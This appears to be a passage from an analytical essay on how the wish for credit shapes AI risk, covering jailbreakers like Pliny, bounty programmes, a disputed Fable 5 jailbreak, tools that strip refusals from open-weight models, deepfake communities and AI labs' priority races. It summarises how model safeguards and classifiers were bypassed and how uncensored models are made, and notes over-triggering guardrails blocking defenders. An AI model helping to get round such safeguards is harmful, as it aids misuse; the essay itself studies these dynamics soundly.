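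Companies that develop open-weight models have the resources to build real competitors. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models matched the cybersecurity skills of closed models (those with private weights) released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

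The institute cautioned that this didn't predict when an open-weight model would match Mythos. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) reports that the next open-weight model the institute tested, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, set a record for such models but remained well behind the American leaders at attacking software. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspects that open-weight models can look strong but generalize less well than the best closed models.

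The narrowing gap is weak evidence that secrecy provokes copying. Open-weight models had matched closed ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that nobody had declared too dangerous to release. Those closed models were already on sale, so rivals had commercial reasons to catch up.

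## What jailbreakers want and what their publicity does

Leahy said that part of GPT-2's appeal was that OpenAI had put it off limits. Many people who jailbreak chatbots give a similar reason. They need only a keyboard, and they know within seconds whether an attempt has worked. A good jailbreak can bring them an audience the same day, so credit is more likely to influence people here than in most kinds of research.

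### Curiosity, fun and credit

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who had attacked chatbots. They conducted the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. They began with the people who posted most about such attacks and asked each one to suggest others. The group included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a weed farm.

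More than half said they did it simply for fun, and curiosity was also a common motive. One described falling into a "trance state" of trial and error that could last an hour or two. Many also worried about harm. One wanted the public to see that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, didn't have the technology under control.

When asked about outside rewards, many interviewees mentioned social credit, either for adding something valuable to the discussion or for getting attention on social media. (The paper uses "many" to mean between seven and thirteen people.) One recalled that about 100,000 people saw a tweet in which ChatGPT rewrote a rap song in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*. Another hoped to be offered a job doing this.

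These numbers don't show that credit matters less than fun. Some people may have named credit only because they were asked about it directly, while others may have played it down out of the modesty that Merton described. The two motives also overlap. A former improvisational comedian said that publishing something, watching the response and answering it were all part of playing.

The interviewees were careful to credit others. One had written a blog post collecting examples of jailbreaks and was anxious to explain, "I didn't come up with all of that stuff." That is generous, but it also suggests that credit mattered in this group, since people who don't care about it have little reason to track who thought of what.

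Inie and colleagues defined the activity as non-malicious and open, so their sample leaves out anyone who kept their jailbreaks private or used them to do harm. The absence of malice among their interviewees is therefore weak evidence about jailbreakers in general. One interviewee also later helped to analyse the interviews. Above all, the study describes the very beginning of the activity, when one participant thought the active community was "at most like a dozen people on Twitter".

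### How the rewards grew

A Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT gained 12,800 members in six months, according to *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023). JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, let users vote on each other's prompts. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) explains that the site sorted prompts by upvotes minus downvotes. Users were supposed to vote for prompts that worked, and the ranking did not account for how much harm a prompt could do.

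Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that 803 accounts had posted between December 2022 and December 2023. About 79% of the accounts shared only one. Another 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days, sharing nine each on average, and the busiest shared 36 in 250 days. So most contributors weren't building a lasting reputation, at least not under one name. Some who posted once could still have wanted attention and failed to get it.

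After jailbreakers attracted attention, companies began to pay skilled ones for red teaming, run public contests and offer bounties, which are rewards for finding specified faults. Jailbreaking had been an occasional hobby, but it became a possible source of income, and a public record of successful jailbreaks could help someone get hired.

### Pliny the Liberator

The best-known jailbreaker goes by Pliny the Liberator and formerly went by Pliny the Prompter. OpenAI released GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024. Pliny posted a jailbreak for it on X at 2:29 that afternoon, according to VentureBeat (2024), which then interviewed Pliny about it.

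Pliny gave several reasons for jailbreaking. Pliny intensely disliked being told not to do something, and each success felt like "a personal victory" over a company's researchers and resources. Pliny also wanted people to see that safeguards don't work, and thought that removing them would make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. Pliny was doing contract work at the time, including some red teaming, and said that AI developers had been "quite impressed".

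Fame isn't on that list. Pliny posted within hours and always under a recognizable name, much as you would expect from someone who wanted either fame or only to warn the public. Cases where Pliny could have had money without publicity are more revealing.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack constitutional classifiers, a new defence that uses separate AI systems to screen what goes into a model and what comes out. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the company had already invited independent jailbreakers to test a prototype in a bounty programme. The public contest had eight levels, all concerning chemical weapons, and entrants had to pass every level with the same jailbreak. VentureBeat reported that a fault in the website let Pliny and others advance through the levels without jailbreaking anything.

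The show notes to *Jailbreaking AGI*, Latent Space's podcast interview with Pliny and a colleague called John V, give Pliny's side of the quarrel that followed. Pliny's complaints included faults in the website, errors by the automated judge, and rules that changed during the contest. Pliny wanted the contest data to be public, and chose not to compete for a $30,000 bounty. Both guests belong to BT6, a group of 28 hackers that isn't interested in work if it can't publish the data, and they have turned down jobs from companies. Their Discord community had 40,000 members by this time.

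Each side had a reasonable case. If the data stays private, contestants improve one company's defences and nobody else learns from their attacks. But publishing the successful attacks from this contest could have shown people how to get information about chemical weapons from a model.

Pliny turned down a chance to win $30,000, which counts against money as the main motive. The refusal fits a sincere belief in openness and a desire for credit equally well, because public data would show everyone who had broken what. The show notes also claim that hackers had found one type of attack obvious years before academics "discovered" it, and that Pliny had predicted a form of misuse 11 months before Anthropic disclosed a case. The podcast's hosts may have written those boasts, but they evidently expected the audience to care who was first.

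### Private reports and public posts

Anyone who finds a jailbreak can report it to the developer or post it publicly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that got the model to answer five forbidden questions about biology. Participants had to pass vetting, and a non-disclosure agreement covered their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their correspondence. OpenAI (2026) made this a permanent private programme in July and doubled the reward. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) also described an invitation-only scheme, which the company said let it give participants timely feedback.

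OpenAI's bounty gives its main reward to whoever is first, as under the priority rule, but it takes away the publicity because the winner can't show anyone the attack. A person with a one-in-twenty chance of winning could expect, on average, $1,250 from the original reward and $2,500 from the doubled one, plus whatever OpenAI chose to pay for partial success. Posting a jailbreak publicly requires no vetting, and even a minor one reaches people within minutes. Posting is worth more to someone who already has followers. Bounties therefore probably appeal most to skilled people without an audience, and least to the celebrities whose jailbreaks spread furthest.

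A jailbreaker who wants to be first and gives the developer a week to respond may be scooped by somebody who gives no warning. Private reports can also go unanswered. Shen and colleagues told four model developers what they had found, and only one had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted their paper. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers didn't know where to send a report, which gives them a further reason to post publicly.

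### Who gains when a jailbreak is public

A public jailbreak reaches attackers and the developer at the same time, so its effect depends largely on which of them acts first. In 2023 jailbreaks spread slowly, usually appearing first on Reddit or Discord and reaching prompt-collecting websites an average of 23 days later. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Shen and colleagues found comments in which users asked each other not to post these prompts publicly, because they didn't want anyone to detect the prompts.

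The desire for credit helps defenders in one respect, because people who want credit for a jailbreak have reason to show it to everyone, including the company that can block it. Those who want to use a jailbreak have reason to keep it quiet.

Publicizing a jailbreak helps only if the company acts, and in 2023 OpenAI took months to act. Shen and colleagues asked three versions of its GPT-3.5 model forbidden questions, with and without prompts from the 11 largest families of jailbreaks. The table gives the share of questions the model answered.

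| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | over 99% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | over 99% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

The model answered many of the questions without any jailbreak because they included requests for legal advice and help with political campaigns, which OpenAI's policy also prohibited. By November, most of the jailbreaks caused the model to refuse even harmless questions, such as a simple sum. OpenAI had apparently found a way to recognize the jailbreak prompts, and publication must have made that easier.

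But recognizing a prompt doesn't remove the weakness it exploits. When the researchers altered the prompts, the average share of questions answered rose from 10% to as much as 39%, and the share for the most effective prompt rose from 48% to as much as 86%. This agrees with Pliny's experience. VentureBeat wrote that OpenAI had patched the GPT-4o jailbreak, but Pliny told the same reporter that no developer had ever fully patched one, and that prompts that had supposedly stopped working needed only a little effort to make them work again.

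Developers can respond faster than OpenAI did in 2023. Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data from that year. It missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They then retrained it every week on its own classifications, without human help, and this version missed 0.3% while wrongly flagging one harmless message in a thousand. The method worked because popular jailbreaks changed gradually. Piet and colleagues assumed attackers weren't trying to evade the detector and expected it to fail against a completely new kind of attack.

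The jailbreaks people post also seem less dangerous than the publicity suggests. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 attacks from online communities between January and May 2025 and rated each out of 100. The highest score was 47, well below the 67 needed to count as high risk. This is partly because the scoring gives equal weight to potential harm, sophistication and popularity, so an attack with top marks for harm and sophistication that nobody had adopted would score only 66. People may also keep their most dangerous discoveries to themselves. The paper's success rates, which range from 2% to 17% depending on the analysis, are too inconsistent to show how well the attacks worked.

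None of these researchers measured the harm done with published jailbreaks, and none could observe what would have happened if nobody had published them. Their evidence suggests that publicity helps defenders somewhat when a company runs the model itself and watches for new attacks. This doesn't apply to uncensored models, which people have altered to stop refusing harmful requests.

### The Fable 5 episode

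Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public on 9 June 2026. It had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organizations received, but much stronger safeguards. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said red teams had spent 1,000 hours attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Within days of the release, two unconnected parties said they had bypassed the safeguards.

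The jailbreaker Pliny announced on X that Fable 5 had been "liberated" and posted screenshots of answers about subjects such as hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that anyone could find. In its view, Pliny had overcome the model's reluctance to answer but not the separate classifiers that guard against the worst dangers.

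Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders couldn't inspect its records. But the dispute did little to stop people from accepting the claim. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, stated as fact that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks, and a commenter on the post credited Pliny. A jailbreaker can evidently get credit for a claim before anyone has established how significant it is.

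The other claim, from researchers at Amazon, had far greater consequences. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

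Anthropic had privately shown the report to Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, for an opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris objected that the report described ordinary defensive work. The Amazon researchers had given the model code with known or deliberately planted flaws. The model repaired the code, and the researchers then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris argued that defenders do this every day and that a model that couldn't do it would be worse at protecting software.

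Anthropic's own tests support this objection. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration, and many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they didn't already have.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from Moussouris, an expert it chose, though she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. Dozens of others signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. By her account, they hadn't read the report and were convinced that the controls weren't worth the harm to defenders, whatever it said, so their letter is no evidence of how dangerous the jailbreak was.

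The government's reaction isn't a reliable measure of the danger either. Senator Mark Warner asked whether the administration had imposed the controls out of hostility to Anthropic rather than an objective concern about security. The government lifted them on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic blocked it, but admitted that the new classifier also stopped more harmless requests during routine coding. Moussouris still complained about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" after the controls ended. An overrated jailbreak can therefore do damage even if no attacker uses it, because the response makes the model less useful to everyone else.

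Pliny's public boast led to an argument, but the shutdown followed a report that hardly any outsiders had seen, so the episode doesn't show that seeking credit caused the shutdown. Secrecy made the report harder to assess, because other experts could have repeated Anthropic's comparison with weaker models if they had known what to test. This partly supports Pliny's demand for open data, at least for findings that turn out to be harmless.

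Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft asks four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many different harmful tasks does it work for?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can other people get hold of it?

On Anthropic's and Moussouris's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first question and, because of the manual steps, probably on the third. Being first does not affect the score, though it matters a great deal on social media. Under the fourth question, a jailbreaker who seeks publicity by posting a working prompt makes the jailbreak more severe.

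## Makers of uncensored and deepfake models

People who make uncensored models or deepfakes can win an audience online, much as jailbreakers do. Deepfakes are videos or pictures in which AI replaces one person's likeness with another's. Some deepfake communities disapprove of abuse and others applaud it, so comparing them helps show when concern for reputation makes people careful.

### A few busy accounts and many newcomers

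The fullest count of uncensored models is in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The company searched the main site for sharing open-weight models and found 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and March 2026. A model counts as original if its publisher removed the refusals rather than repackaging someone else's version. At least 1,055 accounts produced these models; 61% of the accounts published only one, while the 22 most active published 31% of the total. The table shows what those figures imply.

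| Accounts | Number | Share of original models | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The busiest | 22 | 31% | 49 |
| Others with more than one model | about 390 | about 50% | 4.5 |
| Accounts with one model | about 640 | about 19% | 1 |

Other accounts repackage the originals so that they run on ordinary computers. 10a Labs found 8,164 of these copies, 52% of them made by three accounts. The busiest account made 2,905. It takes public requests, has held about 3,000 discussions with users and automates part of the work. Another chose models whose descriptions contained words associated with uncensoring. The third belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only 364 of which were among the copies 10a Labs counted.

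None of these three could claim priority for the models they copied. They may have gained prestige as reliable suppliers, but user demand explains the busiest account's work at least as well. Because of the copies, a maker who later regrets a release can't undo it.

These counts are uncertain. GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 search results in one pass and rejected 30% as irrelevant, but 10a Labs didn't compare its decisions with human judgements, so its error rate is unknown. 10a Labs also collected everything published by 15 accounts already known to be prolific, which probably makes output look more concentrated than it is. The study covers only one site, and an account isn't necessarily one person.

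Other researchers have reached different totals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models, including copies and models never trained to refuse. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) examined 8,608 entries. According to 10a Labs, the top 5% of producers in that study accounted for 60% of the models. The finding that a few accounts produce many of the models therefore seems more reliable than any particular total.

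Late in 2025 a programmer released software that automates the removal of refusals from models. People published an average of 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the release, and 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. They used the software to make 54% of the new models in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period after the release, people made about 155 models a month in other ways, still well above 89. But they may have made some of those with the same software without labelling them, and the monthly number may already have been growing before the release.

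Automation offers a rough test of whether makers want credit, because people have less reason to do a difficult task for credit once software can do it in minutes. Yet the number of producers grew from about 640 to at least 1,055. About 49% of those who used the software stopped after one model, compared with 69 to 75% of those who used some older methods. Most of the newcomers were probably not seeking credit for technical skill.

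Makers of uncensored models could have wanted credit for speed, since each new open-weight model gives someone the chance to release the first uncensored version. One account altered models from 72 families in 79 days. Whoever ran it may have been racing to be first each time, or may have just run the same software on every available model.

The motives of the one-off contributors are as unclear as those of people who shared a single jailbreak. People who build on these models generally get little attention. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model, with about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. More than a third of the stars went to 109 programs that used one producer's models.

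GPT-5 classified a quarter of the programs as explicitly malicious, meaning they were for purposes such as fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. Uncensored models have legitimate uses too. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the head of an AI security company mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals. The same article describes a person in a chat room for Islamic State supporters who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives. Evidence of harm remains anecdotal, because developers can't see what people do with models they run on their own machines.

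### The makers' reasons

10a Labs counted models without asking why people made them, but some of the best-known makers have published their reasons. In *uncensored models*, Eric Hartford agrees that popular public chatbots should resist questions about making bombs or methamphetamine, but he objects to applying a few American companies' values to everyone. "Every demographic and interest group deserves their model," he writes, and he wants people to be able to choose the values their models follow. In a 2023 interview, he compared uncensored models to the printing press and the car, which he thought people could have delayed but not stopped.

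Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the software that automates the work, told NPR that criminals use AI models because the models are tools that anyone can use. He also objected that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, which creates an intellectual climate he doesn't want to work in. He argued that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever.

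Neither man names credit as a reason, but people often play that motive down, so their conduct is also relevant. Hartford's website introduces him as the creator of his models, says that he has "ascended into the role of AI Scientist" after 25 years as a software engineer, and invites donations. His reputation in this field has led to paid work, since a company that sells access to AI models commissioned an uncensored one from him, according to 10a Labs.

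The documentation for Weidmann's software includes a request that anyone who uses it in research cite him by name and acknowledge the earlier work it builds on. In The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), he said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads, and that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

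These details show that both men care about being known for their work, as most people do, but not that either would stop without the recognition. Requests for citation are routine in research software. Weidmann may have mentioned the 90 minutes because it shows how little the safeguards on open-weight models achieve, which supports his argument as well as his reputation.

Other makers are businesses and would have a financial reason to continue even if nobody admired them. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, describes a Palo Alto start-up that advertises AI that "doesn't say no". Its latest product is a Chinese open-weight model, released the month before, without many of the usual safeguards. Lin and colleagues mention a service running on uncensored models that reportedly has more than 14,000 active users, many of whom pay $19.99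 a month.

AI-Radar, a technology news site, reports that Meta sent Weidmann's project a legal notice about altered versions of its Llama models, and that the project removed them from every site under its control. But Weidmann told NPR he was working to keep his software available even if the sites that host uncensored models take them down.

### A deepfake project that turned people away

In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues examine how such developers reason. They interviewed 11 people, including developers, moderators and users, from a project that makes free deepfake software. They chose the project because it had publicly declared that its software was for ethical uses only. They cite a 2019 finding that 96% of deepfakes online were nonconsensual pornography.

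Members gave three main reasons for thinking they could do little about misuse. One was the licence, which lets anyone use the software for any purpose and requires later versions to carry the same terms. A leader said, "There are no restrictions on it. And we can't do anything about that." But this leader had helped choose the licence. By the time of the interviews, changing it would have required the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous.

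Members also believed that deepfakes were inevitable. When the interviewer raised the possibility that someone had used the software to influence an election, one leader replied that without it, that person would have found another app. Others said the software was only a tool, and one compared blaming its developers to blaming a paint manufacturer for an offensive painting.

These arguments were hardest to defend when members discussed a filter to block pornography. Most thought it pointless because anyone could remove it from the code. One leader thought it would backfire by driving people to an unfiltered copy whose community had no rules or moderators. But another member pointed out that people who want to make abusive pornography often have little interest in how the software works, so a filter would stop many of them even if good programmers could remove it. If that is right, the developers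 had more influence over misuse than the talk of neutral tools and inevitability suggests. The leaders decided against a filter, so nobody tested whether it would work.

Yet the leaders did ban people who asked for help with pornography, and they refused to give technical advice for purposes they disapproved of. One called this the best they could do, but admitted that people would simply not mention bad intentions. The software was hard enough to use that refusing help could have been a real obstacle, but Widder and colleagues didn't measure how many people gave up.

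The leaders had some moral motives. They spoke of consent, and one worried that a request might involve a neighbour's child. They also wanted to protect their reputation. Because news reports had linked the project with pornography, Google removed it from search results, GitHub put it behind a login page, and Discord banned some members. One leader said the project's public statements were a response to this treatment. He also adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would remove the login page.

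Another leader said he wouldn't feel particularly bad if someone misused the software, but that he would mind if the result went viral with the project's name attached. Reputation gave him a reason to prevent visible misuse, but much less reason to look for hidden misuse. One leader sometimes learned from automatic crash reports that people were making pornography. He tried not to read those details and didn't ban the users, because the reports helped him improve the software.

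The wish for credit also made some deepfakes less deceptive. Hobbyists who had spent a long time on a video wanted viewers to know it was fake, because otherwise nobody would admire the work. Professionals labelled theirs to attract clients. But the wish for admiration also led makers to pursue greater realism, and the leaders among them were improving the software to achieve it. People who did not intend to label their videos could use those improvements too.

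### Where the audience approves of harm

Forum members who want abusive images reward different behaviour. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied a long-running discussion on a message board where people share sexual images they have made of real people without consent. The researchers collected 282,154 comments from June to November 2025 and analysed only the text. They labelled 400 posts by hand and trained software to label the rest.

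The software identified 21,662 posts that praised something another person had shared and 3,754 that criticized it. When someone shared a file for customizing an image model, about 90% of the reactions were positive. People who shared such resources received an average of 1.2 replies per post, compared with 0.9 for people who shared images. The software was least reliable at recognizing the purpose of a post and missed many cases, but praise outnumbered criticism by so much that these errors probably don't change the overall finding.

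Medeiros and colleagues found that a few people received much of the attention. Posters on this board are anonymous unless they choose a name, and only 391 did so. The ten named users who attracted the most replies and reactions wrote 61 of the 100 posts that received the most. The wording is unclear, but Medeiros and colleagues seem to mean the top 100 among named users' posts. If so, the result is less striking, because these ten people got most of the attention by posting so much. They wrote 66% of all the posts by named users.

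They also taught more than other named users did. About 3.7% of their posts gave instructions or resources, compared with 0.5% for the others. Among all named users, 71 started posting their own images during the study, and 40 of those had previously exchanged messages with someone who taught. Medeiros and colleagues don't report how many people received the same help and never made an image, so the figure doesn't show that teaching caused anyone to start. People on this forum could gain attention by giving the kind of help that the deepfake project refused. Lin and colleagues found that experienced users of uncensored models also guided beginners on underground crime forums.

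The contrast suggests that credit and prestige discourage harm when a person's audience disapproves of it and reward harm when the audience approves. This would also explain how a wish for recognition could draw Leahy to GPT-2 and later help to stop him.

But the two communities differ in other ways. People who object to abusive images are unlikely to join a forum devoted to them, so the forum's members may have had different values before they had any reputation there. The deepfake study relies on what 11 people said about themselves, while the forum study counts what people posted. The deepfake project also faced more than disapproval, because GitHub, Google and Discord could cut it off from its users. Its leaders adopted rules after outsiders penalized it, which is some evidence that the penalties led to the rules. Even so, a leader complained that a rival project, which directed users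 to a pornography site for technical help, apparently hadn't faced the same restrictions.

Users of uncensored models want a model that answers everything, while employers, journalists and the sites that host the models may worry that they will help people build bombs or commit fraud. A maker who uses a real name has to satisfy both groups. Hartford's essay does this by conceding that some information is dangerous and defending the models on the grounds of cultural choice. Concern for his reputation may therefore influence how he defends his work more than what he releases, although his published reasons could equally be sincere.

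### Contributors without a name

Anonymous users wrote more than 95% of all posts on the message board, including 94.5% of image-sharing posts and 90.1% of instructional posts. They could enjoy praise for a particular post, but they couldn't build up prestige because nobody could connect it with their next one. Few people would contribute anonymously if they mainly wanted a lasting reputation, so most of the activity evidently doesn't depend on prestige. This supports the view that credit is a minor motive.

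Credit may still matter more for teaching. Named users wrote about 4% of all posts but about 10% of the teaching posts. The prospect of becoming known may have encouraged them to help beginners, or people already committed to the forum may have been more likely both to choose a name and to teach.

Medeiros and colleagues stress that anonymous users wrote 93.2% of the posts that targeted private individuals and 97.1% of those that referred to minors, but anonymous users also wrote 95.7% of all posts. Named users were slightly over-represented in the first category and slightly under-represented in the second. Having a name, and so a reputation to lose, did little to restrain people here, as one would expect if the audience didn't disapprove. These names were pseudonyms, however, so we can't infer from this how people would behave if their families or employers could identify them.

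Some long-standing members held back in public because they feared the law. They moved more extreme material to private encrypted groups, citing American legislation. This reduced what outsiders could see, but not necessarily what the members made.

Medeiros and colleagues also studied six Reddit communities where people advertised commercial apps for making such images. The ten most prolific advertisers received only about six replies per hundred posts, so attention can't have been much of a reward. The apps gave free use to people who recruited paying customers, and two thirds of the users who mentioned an app also posted a recruitment link. In October 2025 the most frequently mentioned app reserved the right to cancel these rewards. Mentions of it then fell sharply, and most of the rest were complaints about the lost rewards.

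## Credit, secrecy and safety inside AI companies

Motives are harder to separate inside AI companies than among hobbyists, because most things that bring an employee credit also help the employer. Companies also have prestige of their own, which they can use to attract investment and recruits. Since 2025 the leading companies have raced one another to scientific results, mostly in mathematics. Theorems aren't sold, so the wish to be first is easier to see in these races than in product launches. The races reveal less about safety, because a sign error in a proof doesn't endanger anyone.

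### A medal announced early

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a model that reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. OpenAI announced its result right after the closing ceremony, while DeepMind waited until the following Monday, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, which also quotes the exchange that followed. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said his company had respected the organizers' request that all AI labs wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their applause. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that a board member had asked OpenAI only to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had happily agreed.

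Harmonic, another AI company, said the organizers had asked it and the other participating companies to wait until 28 July, as *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reports. Both sides may be telling the truth, because OpenAI may never have received that request. Brown also said that the company had spoken to just one organizer.

OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's answers, while the Olympiad's own coordinators officially graded DeepMind's. DeepMind had prepared to announce on the agreed date but, with the organizers' permission, moved its announcement forward after OpenAI announced. Harmonic kept to the original date. DeepMind's earlier announcement didn't reduce the checking, because the coordinators had already finished it. The early announcements mainly risked taking a week of attention away from the students.

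### A rumour and 10,000 agents

The race over the Navier–Stokes problem, mentioned earlier, left a much fuller record. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began training a new model on 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set with a $1 million reward for each. They set the new model to work on all the open ones.

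OpenAI ran the model as a team of agents, copies that work on a task and send one another messages. The group that settled the Navier–Stokes problem had about 10,000 agents working at once and took 88 hours. An older model took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof shows that a fluid under a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The official statement of the problem allows such a force, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that mathematicians expected this version to be much easier than the one without a force.

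The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic. They had worked together privately for about a year, without official backing from either employer, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026). They had used several companies' models to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity, building on years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

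OpenAI contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge and says it offered to release the results together and recognize their priority. The talks went badly. Buckmaster alleges that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible paper because he worked at Anthropic. Buckmaster's and Bubeck's accounts of their private conversations differ. Buckmaster and Alpöge published on Monday 7 September, and OpenAI published the next day.

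The pair's behaviour is unusually good evidence of how a rival affects researchers' care, because their intentions are known from both before and after publication. On 3 September, Buckmaster told an OpenAI mathematician that they had decided not to rush out a computer-checked proof with an unpolished paper. Four days later they published three results with write-ups that Buckmaster apologized for, describing one as "AI slop". He said they would have preferred to spend weeks making the proofs readable and blamed outside pressure for the change.

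But the team didn't skip the computer check. They believed they had a fourth result, but held it back while its check was unfinished. This is one team's account of its own motives, and it concerns clarity rather than safety, but it is close to a comparison that nobody has yet made for safety testing.

OpenAI denied using the pair's work. Bubeck told reporters that the model had solved its version of the viscosity-free problem in a totally different way, although Scientific American noted that the method in the full Navier–Stokes proof was similar to the pair's. Buckmaster had been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem* quotes a denial that prompts from the previous two months could have influenced the system in any way, including through training. OpenAI was more cautious in its own post, where it said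 that nobody had looked at the pair's data to solve the problem, but that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The two statements are compatible if the second refers to data from before those two months.

OpenAI's use of the model also bears on safety. The company put thousands of copies to work four days after training began, and replaced them with a further-trained version partway through. One proposal mentioned earlier would have developers test a new model for at least ten days before using it internally. OpenAI said it kept the same strict safeguards as in all its evaluations of leading models, including monitoring and isolation, and the agents read a stored copy of the internet. These precautions would have limited the damage from any misbehaviour.

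OpenAI said it started when it did because of the rumour and the model's sudden improvement. So a priority race helped determine when a company first used a very capable model on a large scale. Outsiders can't tell whether the race also shortened any tests.

### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI attached a notice to each explaining the gap. It also revised 14 others, in some cases only to clarify assumptions or update a citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch he suspected people would find more errors.

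The 17 manuscripts make up about 2.4% of the total, but that count covers only manuscripts with faults that someone had already noticed. About half of all the manuscripts were unverified at release, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. OpenAI could have posted the verified half and held the rest until it had checked them. It might then have lost priority on some of the problems, and it would have had a less impressive headline.

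OpenAI said it wanted "to push the frontier of human knowledge". The Association for Human Mathematics, a new group of mathematicians, objected in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that nobody in mathematics had asked for the work. It added that an advisory group on mathematics and AI had begun its first statement by telling companies not to test advanced problems on internal models. Much of the work of finding the remaining mistakes now falls to mathematicians. Lucas Holt made a similar complaint about people who publish software flaws and leave a stranger to deal with them.

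### A slower release, and a complaint from biologists

OpenAI let a committee of five outside experts check its proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The committee kept the material confidential during the review. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes the findings. A computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but people have to judge whether the theorem is the one the company announced. OpenAI's theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the company had constructed Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

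The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. This was mainly unfair to the people who did that work, but it could also mislead others about how much the model had contributed. OpenAI's announcement had already put its claim on record, so it had little risk of losing priority while it waited for the committee. A company may be more willing to accept a review once it no longer fears being scooped.

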